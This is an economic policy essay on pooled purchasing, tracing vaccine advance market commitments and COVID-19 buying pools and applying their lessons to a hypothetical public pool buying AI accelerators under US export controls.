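Suppose a company can build a vaccine factory for $200 million that will make 100 million doses over its life, at a running cost of $1 each. The company needs $3 a dose to break even. Once the factory exists, any price above $1 is better than leaving it idle, and the buyers know this. If the vaccine is worth $4 a dose to them and the two sides split the difference, the price is $2.50 and the company loses $50 million. A company that foresees this will not build, even if the buyers would have paid $3.50.

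Economists call this the hold-up problem. A binding promise to pay $3.50, made before construction starts, solves it. But Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments* that if the buyers simply add a subsidy to every dose, a lone supplier can build a small factory and collect the whole fund slowly, since a bigger factory would only collect the same money sooner. The buyers do better to tie each company's share of the fund to the capacity it commits to build.

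A large order can also reduce competition. If a pool accounts for most of the demand and gives its whole order to one company for five years, the other suppliers' factories will sit idle for that time. Some will close, and the winner will face fewer rivals at the next tender. Splitting the order avoids this but usually costs more at first. It also shrinks the reward for developing a product first, which matters when nobody has yet invented it.

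### The pneumococcal fund

In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. The World Health Organization estimated at the time that the disease killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been available in rich countries since 2000, and vaccines covering the strains common in poorer countries were already in late-stage trials, so the donors were paying mainly for factories rather than research.

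Gavi launched the scheme in 2009 and called it an advance market commitment. A company could sign up to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi put the annual need at 200 million doses, and a company that committed to supply 15% of that got 15% of the fund. The money was paid as a top-up of $3.50 on each early dose, so the company earned $7.00 a dose until its share ran out, and $3.50 or less afterwards.

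A contract for 30 million doses a year came with $225 million from the fund. This paid the top-up on the first 64 million doses, or about 21% of the contract. Over the full ten years it raised the average price from $3.50 to $4.25. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists all five rounds of contracts:

| Signed | Manufacturer | Doses a year | Long-run price at signing | Share of fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
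| March 2010 | GSK | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
| December 2011 | GSK | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
| December 2011 | Pfizer | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $3.40 | $180 million |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $3.40, then $3.30 | $195 million |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
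| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

UNICEF held back part of the forecast demand in each of the first four rounds to leave room for newcomers, which it hoped would bring lower prices. After the first round, 70% of the fund was still available. But for ten years GSK and Pfizer won every contract, and the only newcomer later got 5% of the money.

That newcomer, the Serum Institute, had started work in 2008 with PATH, a health non-profit, and funding from the Gates Foundation. *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)* (Alderson, Sethna and colleagues, 2021) describes how the partners cut costs by improving three manufacturing steps. Trials in people began in 2014, and in December 2019 WHO approved the vaccine for purchase by UN agencies. Its price of $2 was about 30% below the lowest that GSK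 or Pfizer had offered.

### The dispute over what the money achieved

Purchases under the scheme rose from 5.5 million doses in 2010 to 176 million in 2017. The dispute is over how much of this growth in supply would have happened without the scheme.

Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine, which Gavi bought under an advance commitment, with the rotavirus vaccine, which it bought over a similar period without one. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. This is suggestive, but it is one comparison between two different products, and the three economists had helped design the commitment. They accept that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

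Gavi's final evaluation used three other vaccines for comparison and also concluded that the scheme had probably raised coverage. But it added that demand might have been high anyway because the disease was so widespread. An earlier study, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, also cited other causes, including a strong WHO recommendation that preceded the scheme.

The case that the money sped up research is much weaker. The final evaluation found no evidence that it had accelerated the vaccines then in development. In Development Today, Manica Balasegaram of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) rejected Gavi's suggestion that the scheme had led GSK and Pfizer to develop their vaccines. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) agree in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* that the effect on research was limited, but suggest that the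 fund may have been too small. They contrast it with the US government's $29.2 billion in vaccine orders during the Covid-19 pandemic, which probably did speed up research. But demand was also urgent then, and the underlying science had received decades of public funding, so those orders are weak evidence that a bigger fund would have been enough.

Critics also think Gavi overpaid. In *Saving the pneumococcal AMC and GAVI*, Light (2011) called the scheme a costly "surplus contract" and blamed it for part of Gavi's funding crisis at the time. The president of PATH, which was helping to develop the Serum Institute's vaccine, replied that the scheme had brought supply and demand into balance sooner (PATH, 2011). In *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*, MSF (2020) objects that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, which cut their prices by only about 15% in a decade.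 Even with the subsidy, shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

Kremer and colleagues defend the price by arguing that a refusal by the manufacturers would have been far worse than overpaying them. By one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4% risk that the manufacturers would refuse $2. They admit that this figure is sensitive to their assumptions, and they think at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

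This is a reasonable defence of paying generously for a life-saving product that is nearly ready, but it does little to show that pooled demand brings in new suppliers. Thirteen years passed between the pledge and the first contract with a newcomer, which had also received substantial grants. Kremer and colleagues suggest that the money UNICEF held back may have encouraged the Serum Institute to keep going, but the Institute's history gives no way to separate that effect from the effect of the grants.

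Inaccurate forecasts also caused problems. MSF blames the early shortages on forecasts that were too low, while Gavi's final evaluation found that forecasts were generally too high and made manufacturers lose confidence in Gavi. The two accounts may each be right about different years.

### Five vaccine suppliers become twenty

Gavi bought approved vaccines from 5 manufacturers in 2001 and from 20 in 2024, nearly half of them in low- and middle-income countries, according to Gavi's *Developing country vaccine industry*. Some of this growth reflects the wider range of vaccines Gavi now supports, so the history of a single product is a better test of whether pooled demand brings in new suppliers.

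In *Shaping markets to benefit global health*, Malhame, Baker and colleagues (2019) study the market for the pentavalent vaccine, which protects against five diseases including diphtheria and tetanus. They worked for Gavi, UNICEF and the Gates Foundation, which shaped this market, so they were well informed but hardly neutral. Only lower-income countries use this vaccine, so its manufacturers had no rich countries to sell it to.

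The number of approved suppliers rose from one in 2005 to five in 2010 and seven in 2015. Some companies each invested more than $100 million over three to ten years. In 2012 the Gates Foundation helped bring in one manufacturer by guaranteeing a volume of sales and paying for technical support. In return, the company set a price about 35% below the next lowest. UNICEF's tender for 2013–16 also left room for manufacturers still awaiting approval. A later estimate found that keeping more suppliers in the market this way cost only $0.15 more per three-dose course than buying as cheaply as possible.

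By 2016 the factories could make about 600 million doses a year for a market of 300 million. UNICEF then ran a tender in two phases and published prices after the first, so that companies could undercut each other in the second. The lowest price fell to $0.60 a dose, compared with about $3.60 in 2005. One manufacturer announced it would stop making the vaccine, and another refused to lower its offer. Both said prices had become unsustainable. The number of companies supplying UNICEF fell from six in 2017 to four in 2019.

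Some exit was probably healthy, since capacity was twice demand, but the companies that left had been useful partly as spare capacity. Gavi (2026) now worries that more will leave, because a funding gap has forced it to buy fewer vaccines and push harder for lower prices. A pool can attract manufacturers by promising steady demand, then drive them away when donors cut its budget.

Gavi is also trying to bring in African manufacturers through a subsidy scheme of about $1 billion over ten years, launched in 2024. The scheme helped secure 13 technology transfer agreements in its first 18 months, according to EMPHNET's *Gavi to propose new incentives aimed at advancing vaccine manufacturing in Africa*. Gavi's staff still proposed adding guaranteed purchases of up to 70 million doses, which suggests they did not expect the subsidies alone to be enough.

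### HIV drugs and China's hospital tenders

Generic HIV drugs are often cited as a success of pooled buying, which helped the industry grow but did not start it. In 2000, a year of standard triple therapy cost more than $10,000 per patient. The Indian company Cipla offered it for $350 in early 2001, before the Global Fund existed and eight years before the Fund's buying pool began. Cipla could legally copy the drugs because India then granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves. Donor money later turned a few early offers into a large market, in which several Indian companies competed and the price of a newer, better combination fell to about $75 a year by 2017.

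China has used a harsher kind of pooling. In late 2018 the government combined public hospitals' orders for 25 medicines in 11 cities and awarded each medicine's contract to a single supplier. Prices fell by an average of 52%. Losing suppliers could still sell privately and meet any hospital demand the contract didn't cover. When the government extended the scheme to most of the country in 2019, it allowed up to three winners for each medicine, and prices fell by about another quarter on average. The larger volumes must account for part of that second fall, but it shows that a buyer can split an order and still get a deep discount.

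Even after the change, each province relied on a single assigned winner, and this caused trouble. In 2021 North China Pharmaceutical failed to deliver the ibuprofen it had promised to Shandong, and the authorities barred it from tenders for nine months. The number of losing companies that left permanently is harder to establish, since a drug maker can drop one medicine and keep making hundreds of others.

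China's tenders worked largely because the medicines were interchangeable. The government admitted generics only after they passed a test of equivalence to the original drug, so hospitals could switch to the winning product fairly easily.

### A quality check that opens the market

WHO prequalification does a similar job for vaccines. A manufacturer submits its trial results and production data to WHO, which assesses them and inspects the factory. UN agencies and Gavi can then buy the product, as BioSpectrum India's *Pneumococcal vaccine from SII achieves WHO prequalification* (2019) notes. The Serum Institute received approval 11 months after it applied.

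A second Indian company, Biological E, followed with its own pneumococcal vaccine. WHO inspectors spent five days at its sites in February 2025, and WHO prequalified the vaccine that November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *BE's Pneubevax14 Gets WHO Pre-Qualification* (2025). A health ministry would have little reason to trust an unfamiliar manufacturer over Pfizer without such a check.

The prequalification check can also remove suppliers abruptly. Two pentavalent vaccines lost their prequalification in the early 2010s, and supply barely met demand until 2012. Both vaccines were prequalified again by 2014. A pool with only one or two approved suppliers could not have maintained supply through such a loss.

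Industry benchmarks for AI chips measure speed, but a ministry also needs to know whether its own software will run on an unfamiliar accelerator without months of repairs. A pool could test this once for all its members and publish the results. This would be cheap, and it might help a small chip designer more than a modest order would.

Nvidia runs the chip industry's most important approval process. Memory makers must get each generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) certified for the accelerator that will use it. In June 2026 Nvidia certified three suppliers for its Rubin generation, according to TechSoda, but early estimates put SK Hynix's share of orders at 60–70% and Samsung's at 20–30%. A supplier that misses one generation usually has to wait for the next. Unlike WHO, which has no stake in which vaccine maker wins, Nvidia is the largest customer for the memory it certifies.

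### Who could be the Serum Institute of chips?

AMD is the obvious candidate, since it already sells GPUs on the open market. A large order could help it pay for better software and would give other buyers some confidence. But AMD is an established company with a finished product, so among the vaccine suppliers it more closely resembles GSK than the Serum Institute.

Google and Amazon also have working chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPUs. This is good evidence that a developer can work at the frontier without relying on Nvidia. A pool would need to persuade Google to sell more TPUs for use outside its own data centres, or Amazon to start selling its Trainium chips, but it would not need to finance a new design. Either company might agree if the price were high enough, though each chip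 it sold would leave one fewer for its own laboratory or cloud customers.

Start-ups come closest to the Serum Institute's position, and they would probably need grants as well as orders. A successful start-up may not stay independent for long. Jackson and Hogg note that Nvidia recently spent over $900 million to hire key staff from the start-up Enfabrica and license its technology. A pool that wanted a lasting competitor would have to attach conditions about independence to its grants.

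Chinese makers such as Huawei and Cambricon rely more on China's own factories, so extra orders for them would take less from TSMC's other customers. But they too are short of memory. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM supply did not go to the four largest AI chip designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* links this to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it ahead of US export controls. Many governments would also hesitate to build public services on Chinese chips, and those that depend on American cloud companies might find doing so awkward.

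### The cost of leaving Nvidia

Members of a pool can share the cost of adapting software written for Nvidia's CUDA. If adapting a common set of programs costs $5 million, that adds 6% to one country's $80 million order, but well under 1% to the combined order of ten such countries.

The difficulty also depends on how the members plan to use the chips. Japan's competition authority, which Jackson and Hogg cite, expects Nvidia to keep its lead in chips for training but sees more room for competition in inference, the running of finished models. A pool that serves hospitals and ministries would mostly do inference. One meant to create a new frontier developer would need chips for training, where CUDA matters more. Google trains its models without CUDA, but it has thousands of engineers and designs its own chips.

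Nvidia could also make it expensive for a pool to split its order. Suppose Nvidia offered 5% off a $100 million order on condition that the pool bought everything from Nvidia. The pool would pay $95 million. If it moved a fifth of the order to AMD, it would lose the discount and pay Nvidia $80 million for the rest. AMD would then have to supply $20 million worth of chips for $15 million, a 25% discount, to keep the pool's total at $95 million.

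The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over rebates of this kind, but the EU's top court sided with Intel in 2024. US officials have reportedly examined whether Nvidia favours customers who buy its complete systems. No authority has found that Nvidia broke the law in this way, and a pool should not count on regulators to intervene. The pool could protect itself by asking from the start for separate bids on each part of the order.

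### Different chips, same factories

The software problem is expensive but solvable. The shared supply chain is a bigger obstacle. When the Serum Institute entered the vaccine market, it brought its own factory, so each dose it made added to the world's supply. A new chip designer usually brings only a design, so it has to compete with established designers for TSMC's production capacity and for HBM.

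While HBM is sold out, an order that doubled AMD's sales would therefore mostly take memory away from Nvidia, and the world would have about as many accelerators as before. The order might still be worthwhile, since a stronger AMD could restrain Nvidia's prices once the shortage ends.

Some designs, such as the start-up Groq's accelerators, avoid the HBM shortage by keeping data in memory on the processor itself. They depend instead on advanced logic production, and AI has so far used only a small share of it. But each chip holds very little data, so a large model has to be spread over hundreds of them, and they suit fast inference much better than training. Of all the possible newcomers, designers of this kind would add most directly to supply as they grew, at least until advanced logic runs short too.

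### Ten-year contracts and two-year chips

The pneumococcal contracts ran for ten years, and a dose at the end was as useful as a dose at the beginning. The Serum Institute could spend 11 years on its vaccine and still find a market for it. An accelerator designer typically needs several years to get from a first plan to volume production, while the leading chips change every year or two. A two-year contract for a named chip therefore ends before a newcomer can respond, while a ten-year contract will leave the buyer with obsolete hardware.

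The pool could get round this by specifying performance instead of a product. It might promise to spend $500 million a year for six years on whichever accelerators run a set of its members' programs most cheaply, with a new competition every year. A start-up could then aim to win in the fourth year, but it would need other funding until then, and the promise would have to remain in force through changes of government in most member countries.

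*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best design for a commitment depends heavily on how far the product is from the market. Chips would therefore probably need two separate instruments. Grants and a long-dated promise would suit new designs, while a commitment tied to capacity would suit chips and components that already exist.

### Aiming at memory

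To increase the world's supply of accelerators, and not just its members' share, a pool has to pay for the scarcest input. A subsidy on finished chips would fail for the reason Kremer and colleagues give for vaccines. If a pool added $5,000 to the price of every accelerator delivered to its members, Nvidia could collect the money by sending them chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, without increasing its output.

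Packaging is a better target for pooled buying than finished chips, but buying it now would come a year or two late. TSMC is already expanding its packaging capacity quickly, towards 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce. A commitment now would probably pay for lines TSMC was going to build anyway. Extra packaging capacity would also sit idle without memory to put in the packages.

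That leaves memory, on which chip designers already spend heavily. Epoch AI estimates that spending on components for the four largest designers' AI chips grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Its estimates imply that those designers used roughly $30 billion of HBM in 2025. At that rate, the $3 billion that the UN hopes to raise would have bought about five weeks' supply.

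A pool could get more for its money by insuring memory makers against a slump than by buying their output today. The memory industry has a long history of gluts, and a company that builds a new production line in 2027 risks having too few buyers in 2031. The pool could promise to buy a stated share of that line's output at a minimum price if other customers disappear. This would cost the pool little if AI demand stayed strong but a lot if demand collapsed, when its members might have better uses for the money.

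The pool would also need a partner that makes accelerators, because HBM is useless on its own and each generation of it is matched to particular chips. AMD or Google could be that partner. The pool would then get finished chips and would not depend on Nvidia's certification list. The contract would also have to reserve packaging capacity at TSMC.

The only three memory makers to negotiate with, Samsung, Hynix and Micron, all belonged to a cartel that fixed the prices of ordinary computer memory between 1998 and 2002. US authorities fined Samsung $300 million and Hynix $185 million, while Micron escaped a European fine by reporting the cartel. A public buyer that published its maximum price and invited all three to bid would risk collusion among them.

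It would also be hard to tell whether the guarantee had added any capacity. Other customers are reportedly already offering to pay for new production lines, so a memory maker might accept a guarantee for a factory it planned to build anyway. The pool could pay only for capacity beyond a company's existing plans, but a company that expects a guarantee has good reason to keep those plans modest.

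## Who is supplied first when supply is short

New suppliers take years to enter the market, so in a shortage manufacturers, and often governments, must decide who waits. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the European Union, the African Union and COVAX, a pool open to every country, all sought the same scarce vaccines at the same time. These three large pools got very different results, and the prices they negotiated explain little of the difference.

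### Two ways into COVAX

Gavi, WHO and CEPI (a foundation that funds vaccine research) set up COVAX in 2020 to order several vaccines before anyone knew which ones worked, then share the successful ones among its members.

Richer countries joined COVAX on a self-financing track and could order enough doses for 10% to 50% of their people. A country that paid $1.60 a dose in advance, and guaranteed the rest of the expected $10.55 price, had to take its share of whatever COVAX bought. A country that paid $3.10 in advance could turn down particular vaccines. Countries on either contract could also buy directly from the same manufacturers, and most of the rich members did, using COVAX as insurance in case the vaccines they had chosen themselves failed.

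Another 92 countries, most of them poor, joined on a second track, where donors paid for most of the doses. Both tracks drew on the same contracts, so the advance payments from rich members were supposed to help COVAX order early for everyone.

Under the allocation rule WHO wrote, each country would receive doses in proportion to its population until all had enough for 20% of their people, which would roughly cover health workers, the elderly and the seriously ill. After that, countries facing the greatest threat from the virus would come first.

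COVAX allocated doses by population, without accounting for the doses a country already had from elsewhere. Canada received AstraZeneca doses in the first round, and Britain took about 540,000 Pfizer doses in 2021, after it had vaccinated much of its adult population. Both had paid for their doses and were entitled to them, but supplying them looked bad. COVAX then reserved its October round for the countries with the lowest vaccination coverage.

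### Why COVAX fell short

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021. In September it cut the forecast to about 1.4 billion, and by the end of the year it had shipped roughly 900 million. It had delivered nearly 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023. Many of the doses delivered in 2021 were donations from rich countries that had ordered too many, and some came with little notice and a short shelf life.

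One common explanation is that rich countries had bought the vaccines first. So and Woo (2020) reported in the BMJ that manufacturers had taken advance orders for 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020. Just over half were for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's population.

COVAX also got its money late. It had raised about $2.4 billion for the poorer countries by the end of 2020 and reached nearly $10 billion only in June 2021, after other buyers had taken most of that year's output. The United States gave nothing in 2020 and pledged $4 billion the following February. Gavi could sign binding contracts only once it had cash or firm pledges, while a rich country's finance ministry could sign first and find the money afterwards.

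India's export halt did the most immediate damage. COVAX was counting on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence, for most of its early supply. In late March 2021, as infections surged at home, India stopped nearly all vaccine exports, and COVAX received almost nothing more from the Institute until late November. COVAX had planned to deliver 237 million AstraZeneca doses by the end of May, but by early June it had delivered about 80 million doses across all vaccines.

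The three causes are connected. COVAX relied on one Indian factory partly because it could not afford to reserve enough doses from other factories in mid-2020, and by the time it could, rich countries had bought their output. Late funding therefore probably deserves more blame than it usually gets. But even a richer COVAX might have had to wait for doses made in American factories, because the US government had priority over them and let very few leave the country before the spring of 2021.

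### The European Union buys for 27 countries

In June 2020 the EU's member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate vaccine purchases for all of them. The Commission paid manufacturers about €2.5 billion in advance from the EU budget, and each government paid the rest of its own bill. Members promised not to hold separate talks with the same companies, which COVAX never asked its members to do. Germany arranged 30 million extra doses from BioNTech anyway. Hungary bought Russian and Chinese vaccines, which the promise did not cover because the Commission had no deal with those makers.

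The Commission offered every member a share of each contract in proportion to its population. A government had five working days to opt out, and others could take up the doses it left. Bulgaria and several other members took less than their full share of the Pfizer vaccine, which was expensive and needed very cold storage. They counted on AstraZeneca's vaccine instead. AstraZeneca delivered only about 30 million of the 120 million doses the EU expected by the end of March 2021, so these countries fell behind.

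Other members covered part of these countries' shortfall. When Pfizer brought forward 10 million doses that spring, 19 governments gave up part of their share so that five of the worst-supplied countries could have 2.85 million extra. Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovenia refused to contribute. Members could also resell doses. By the summer Romania had more vaccine than people willing to take it, and it sold over a million Pfizer doses to Denmark and 700,000 to Ireland.

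AstraZeneca's contract required only its "best reasonable efforts", and the company argued that British factories had to serve Britain first. The Commission sued, and the two sides settled in September 2021. The Commission also gave member states the power to stop exports by companies that were behind on EU orders. Italy used that power in March 2021 to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia.

The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that the EU had started buying COVID-19 vaccines later than Britain and the United States, and that most of its early contracts had no specific remedy for disrupted supply. Still, 70% of adults in the EU were fully vaccinated by the end of August 2021. Bulgaria's share was far lower, mostly because many Bulgarians did not want the vaccine.

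### Africa's purchasing trust

African leaders did not want to depend on COVAX alone. The African Union set up a task team in August 2020, and a new body, the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust, signed contracts for the whole continent. Afreximbank, a development bank owned largely by African states, provided a $2 billion guarantee so that manufacturers would not have to worry about whether each government could pay. In March 2021 the trust ordered 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson, with an option to buy 180 million more. The first monthly shipments went out that August.

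A South African company, Aspen, was filling vials of that vaccine. But South Africa had waived the right to restrict exports in its contract with Johnson & Johnson, and in 2021 millions of doses from Aspen's plant went to Europe. After a public outcry, European governments agreed to send doses back and to leave the plant's later output for Africa. Having a factory on the continent did little for the trust until somebody with power over the exports supported it.

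The US government did something similar in October 2021, when it agreed to take some of its Moderna doses later, which let the trust buy up to 110 million. The trust had been willing to pay for months, but it couldn't buy those doses until a customer ahead of it agreed to wait. By the end of the year, fewer than one in ten Africans were fully vaccinated.

### What got a pool served

The EU had funding ready in the summer of 2020, signed its first binding contract that August and had large factories on its own territory. The African trust signed seven months later. COVAX signed some contracts early, but too few, and the largest supplier of its early doses needed India's permission to export.

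Three pools is a small sample, and the EU was also far richer than the other two, so wealth could explain a lot of this. Comparing two of the EU's suppliers helps because the buyer was the same. Pfizer made most of its EU doses in Belgium and, after a short dip in January 2021, delivered roughly on schedule. AstraZeneca delivered a quarter of what the EU expected, though the EU had signed that contract first. Some of the shortfall came from poor yields at a Belgian plant, which no contract could have fixed. But the EU also had a weak claim on the British factories that were working. Paying and signing early got the EU a place in the queue, but it could not get doses out of a country whose government had blocked their export or had a contract that kept them there.

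Chip buyers can secure the first two conditions in much the same way. A pool that pays in advance and signs a firm contract with penalties for late delivery will do better than one that waits for its members' budgets. It will still compete with hyperscalers that do both on a far larger scale. Consent to export is harder to get because one government controls most of it.

### Washington's permission

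Taiwan has some say over who gets advanced AI chips, because TSMC makes most of them there. In September 2025 the Taiwanese government announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a diplomatic dispute, then suspended them within days. The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. For advanced AI chips the rule applies to exports to any country, and the latest overhaul of the regulations kept that scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A pool that buys Nvidia accelerators from a Taiwanese factory for a data centre in Nairobi is therefore subject to American law.

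India's halt was a sudden response to an emergency, whereas American chip controls are permanent. A pool can read the controls before it signs anything, but they change often.

### The caps of January 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. The research firm Kharon describes it as a worldwide licensing system with three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Germany, which could import AI chips almost freely. The bottom tier was China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, which could expect to be refused licenses.

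All other countries were in the middle group, and each could import a total of about 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027. Chips for specially approved data centres did not count towards the cap, nor did small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer. A government that reached a security agreement with Washington could have its cap doubled.

For the imaginary pool of ten countries that want 2,000 accelerators each, the caps would have mattered mainly if the pool built one shared data centre. Suppose all ten were in the middle tier and bought Nvidia B200s, each of which counts as about 2.3 H100s under the US measure. A country that installed its own 2,000 chips would have used less than a tenth of its cap. Putting all 20,000 in one country would have used about 45,000 of the host's 50,000 H100 equivalents, leaving about 5,000 for its own companies. The rule would have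 penalised the cheapest and most useful arrangement unless the operator won special approval.

It also divided the EU, with ten members in the top tier and 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one. European countries buying jointly would have had to treat a data centre in Warsaw quite differently from one in Berlin.

The Commerce Department never enforced the caps. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress. On 13 May the department announced in a press release that it would cancel and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The department complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and many of those countries agreed.

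Formal cancellation took another 18 months. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In the meantime, it was unclear which parts of the old rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster. A pool negotiating a two-year contract then would not have known which law would apply when the chips shipped.

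### The rules in force since November 2026

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally cancels the Diffusion Rule and has no national caps. Instead, it requires licences for exports to particular countries and for some uses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The rule restores an older licence requirement for three groups of countries, called D:1, D:4 and D:5 in the regulations. D:1 and D:4 include much of Central Asia and the Middle East. D:5 is the arms-embargo list, which includes China and Russia but also poor countries such as Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

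It then adds five countries that the US government regards as likely smuggling routes: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the licence for these five if the exporter reports the sale. Brazil's inclusion is striking because ITS Rio's director had wanted a compute alliance to give the country more access. A Brazilian ministry now needs American permission to import the chips, while Microsoft could install the same ones in São Paulo without a licence.

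The rule also covers rented chips. Since 2009 the Bureau had held that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company that could not buy an accelerator could rent one in Malaysia. Now a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to give companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Shopping and social media companies may still use the chips to run their recommendation systems.

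Licence requirements also depend on a buyer's ownership. In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that a subsidiary of a company based in an arms-embargoed country needs a licence wherever the subsidiary operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

| Standing with Washington, December 2026 | Examples | Importing advanced AI chips | Renting them abroad |
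|---|---|---|---|
| No country-wide licence | Germany, Japan, India, Kenya | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Listed for smuggling risk | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Licence, except for US companies | Usually no licence |
| Groups D:1 and D:4 | Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Licence | Usually no licence |
| Group D:5 (arms embargo) | China, Russia, DR Congo | Licence, with refusal the default | Data centre needs a licence above about 760 H100s |

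In January 2026 the United States agreed to consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, rather than refuse them by default. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under those licences, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

These rules may not last either. The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and it can add countries to the list of five.

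### A pool with mixed members

Suppose Germany, Kenya, Brazil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo bought AI chips through one agency. The German and Kenyan chips could ship as soon as Nvidia had them. Brazil's would need a licence first, and the Congo's would probably never get one. If the agency had promised to share early deliveries by population, it would have to break the promise or leave chips in a warehouse.

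The agency could put all the chips in Kenya and let members use them remotely. Brazil would need no licence, because the new limits on renting apply only to customers from arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Congolese companies could also use the data centre if they and any other customers from such countries together had access to fewer than about 760 H100s. This seems the best arrangement for a pool whose members Washington treats differently, though the 2025 caps would have encouraged the opposite.

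However, it gives Kenya the power that India had over COVAX. In a crisis, Kenya's government could reserve the data centre for its own use, and the other members would lose access to a facility they partly own. A treaty could forbid this, as South Africa's contract forbade the country to block vaccine exports. The pool could also use two or three hosts, though US regulators would count their combined capacity if the sites worked as a single network.

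Chips are harder to swap than vaccines. Romania sold its spare doses to Denmark within weeks, but if Kenya sent spare accelerators to Brazil, the transfer would be a re-export and Brazil would still need the same licence. Members can exchange computing time more easily, and EU states already share time rather than hardware on their joint supercomputers.

One careless member could hurt the others. The Bureau says it may act against countries that tolerate evasion, with measures including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls. If chips disappeared from a shared data centre, the host country would be the obvious target. A pool would need to check who owns its customers about as strictly as a bank does, and many of the universities and small firms it wants to serve have never had to answer such questions.

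Buying Huawei's accelerators instead could expose a pool to legal risk. When the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export law. This makes a pool's threat to buy Chinese chips less convincing, particularly if its members also need American ones.

### Gulf states make their own deals

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both need licences and negotiated directly with Washington. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. If those chips were B200s, G42's share for one year would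 have been more than four times the Diffusion Rule's three-year limit for an ordinary middle-tier country.

The chips came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025, after the Emirati and Saudi governments had promised very large investments in the United States, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-backed Humain. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions.

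A large pool of poorer countries could not easily copy the Gulf states' deals. The Gulf states offered money, cheap energy and a strategic relationship, and Washington could hold one government to its promises about security. In a pool of forty governments, it would have to trust even the least reliable member. The deals also give the strongest potential members a reason to stay out of a pool, much as Brazil and Mexico buy their own flu vaccines outside the Pan American fund. If Abu Dhabi can get 35,000 chips by itself, joining Kenya and Peru would add little to its bargaining power and might complicate its licence.

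Most of the campus is for American cloud companies, and a pool might still benefit from renting chips from them there. The pool would then depend on two governments, since the licences come with conditions about who may use the chips.

### American buyers first

Licences determine whether a country may receive chips at all, but some members of Congress also want to influence the order of delivery. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate added to its annual defence bill in October 2025, would have given American customers a right of first refusal before a chipmaker could get certain export licences. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, which argues against the Act, reports that the Act's supporters said US buyers should not have to wait behind China's technology giants.

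A chipmaker seeking a licence would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to Americans, had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the export to create one, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. A sold-out supplier has a backlog by definition, so in a shortage the backlog condition would effectively ban the exports it covered.

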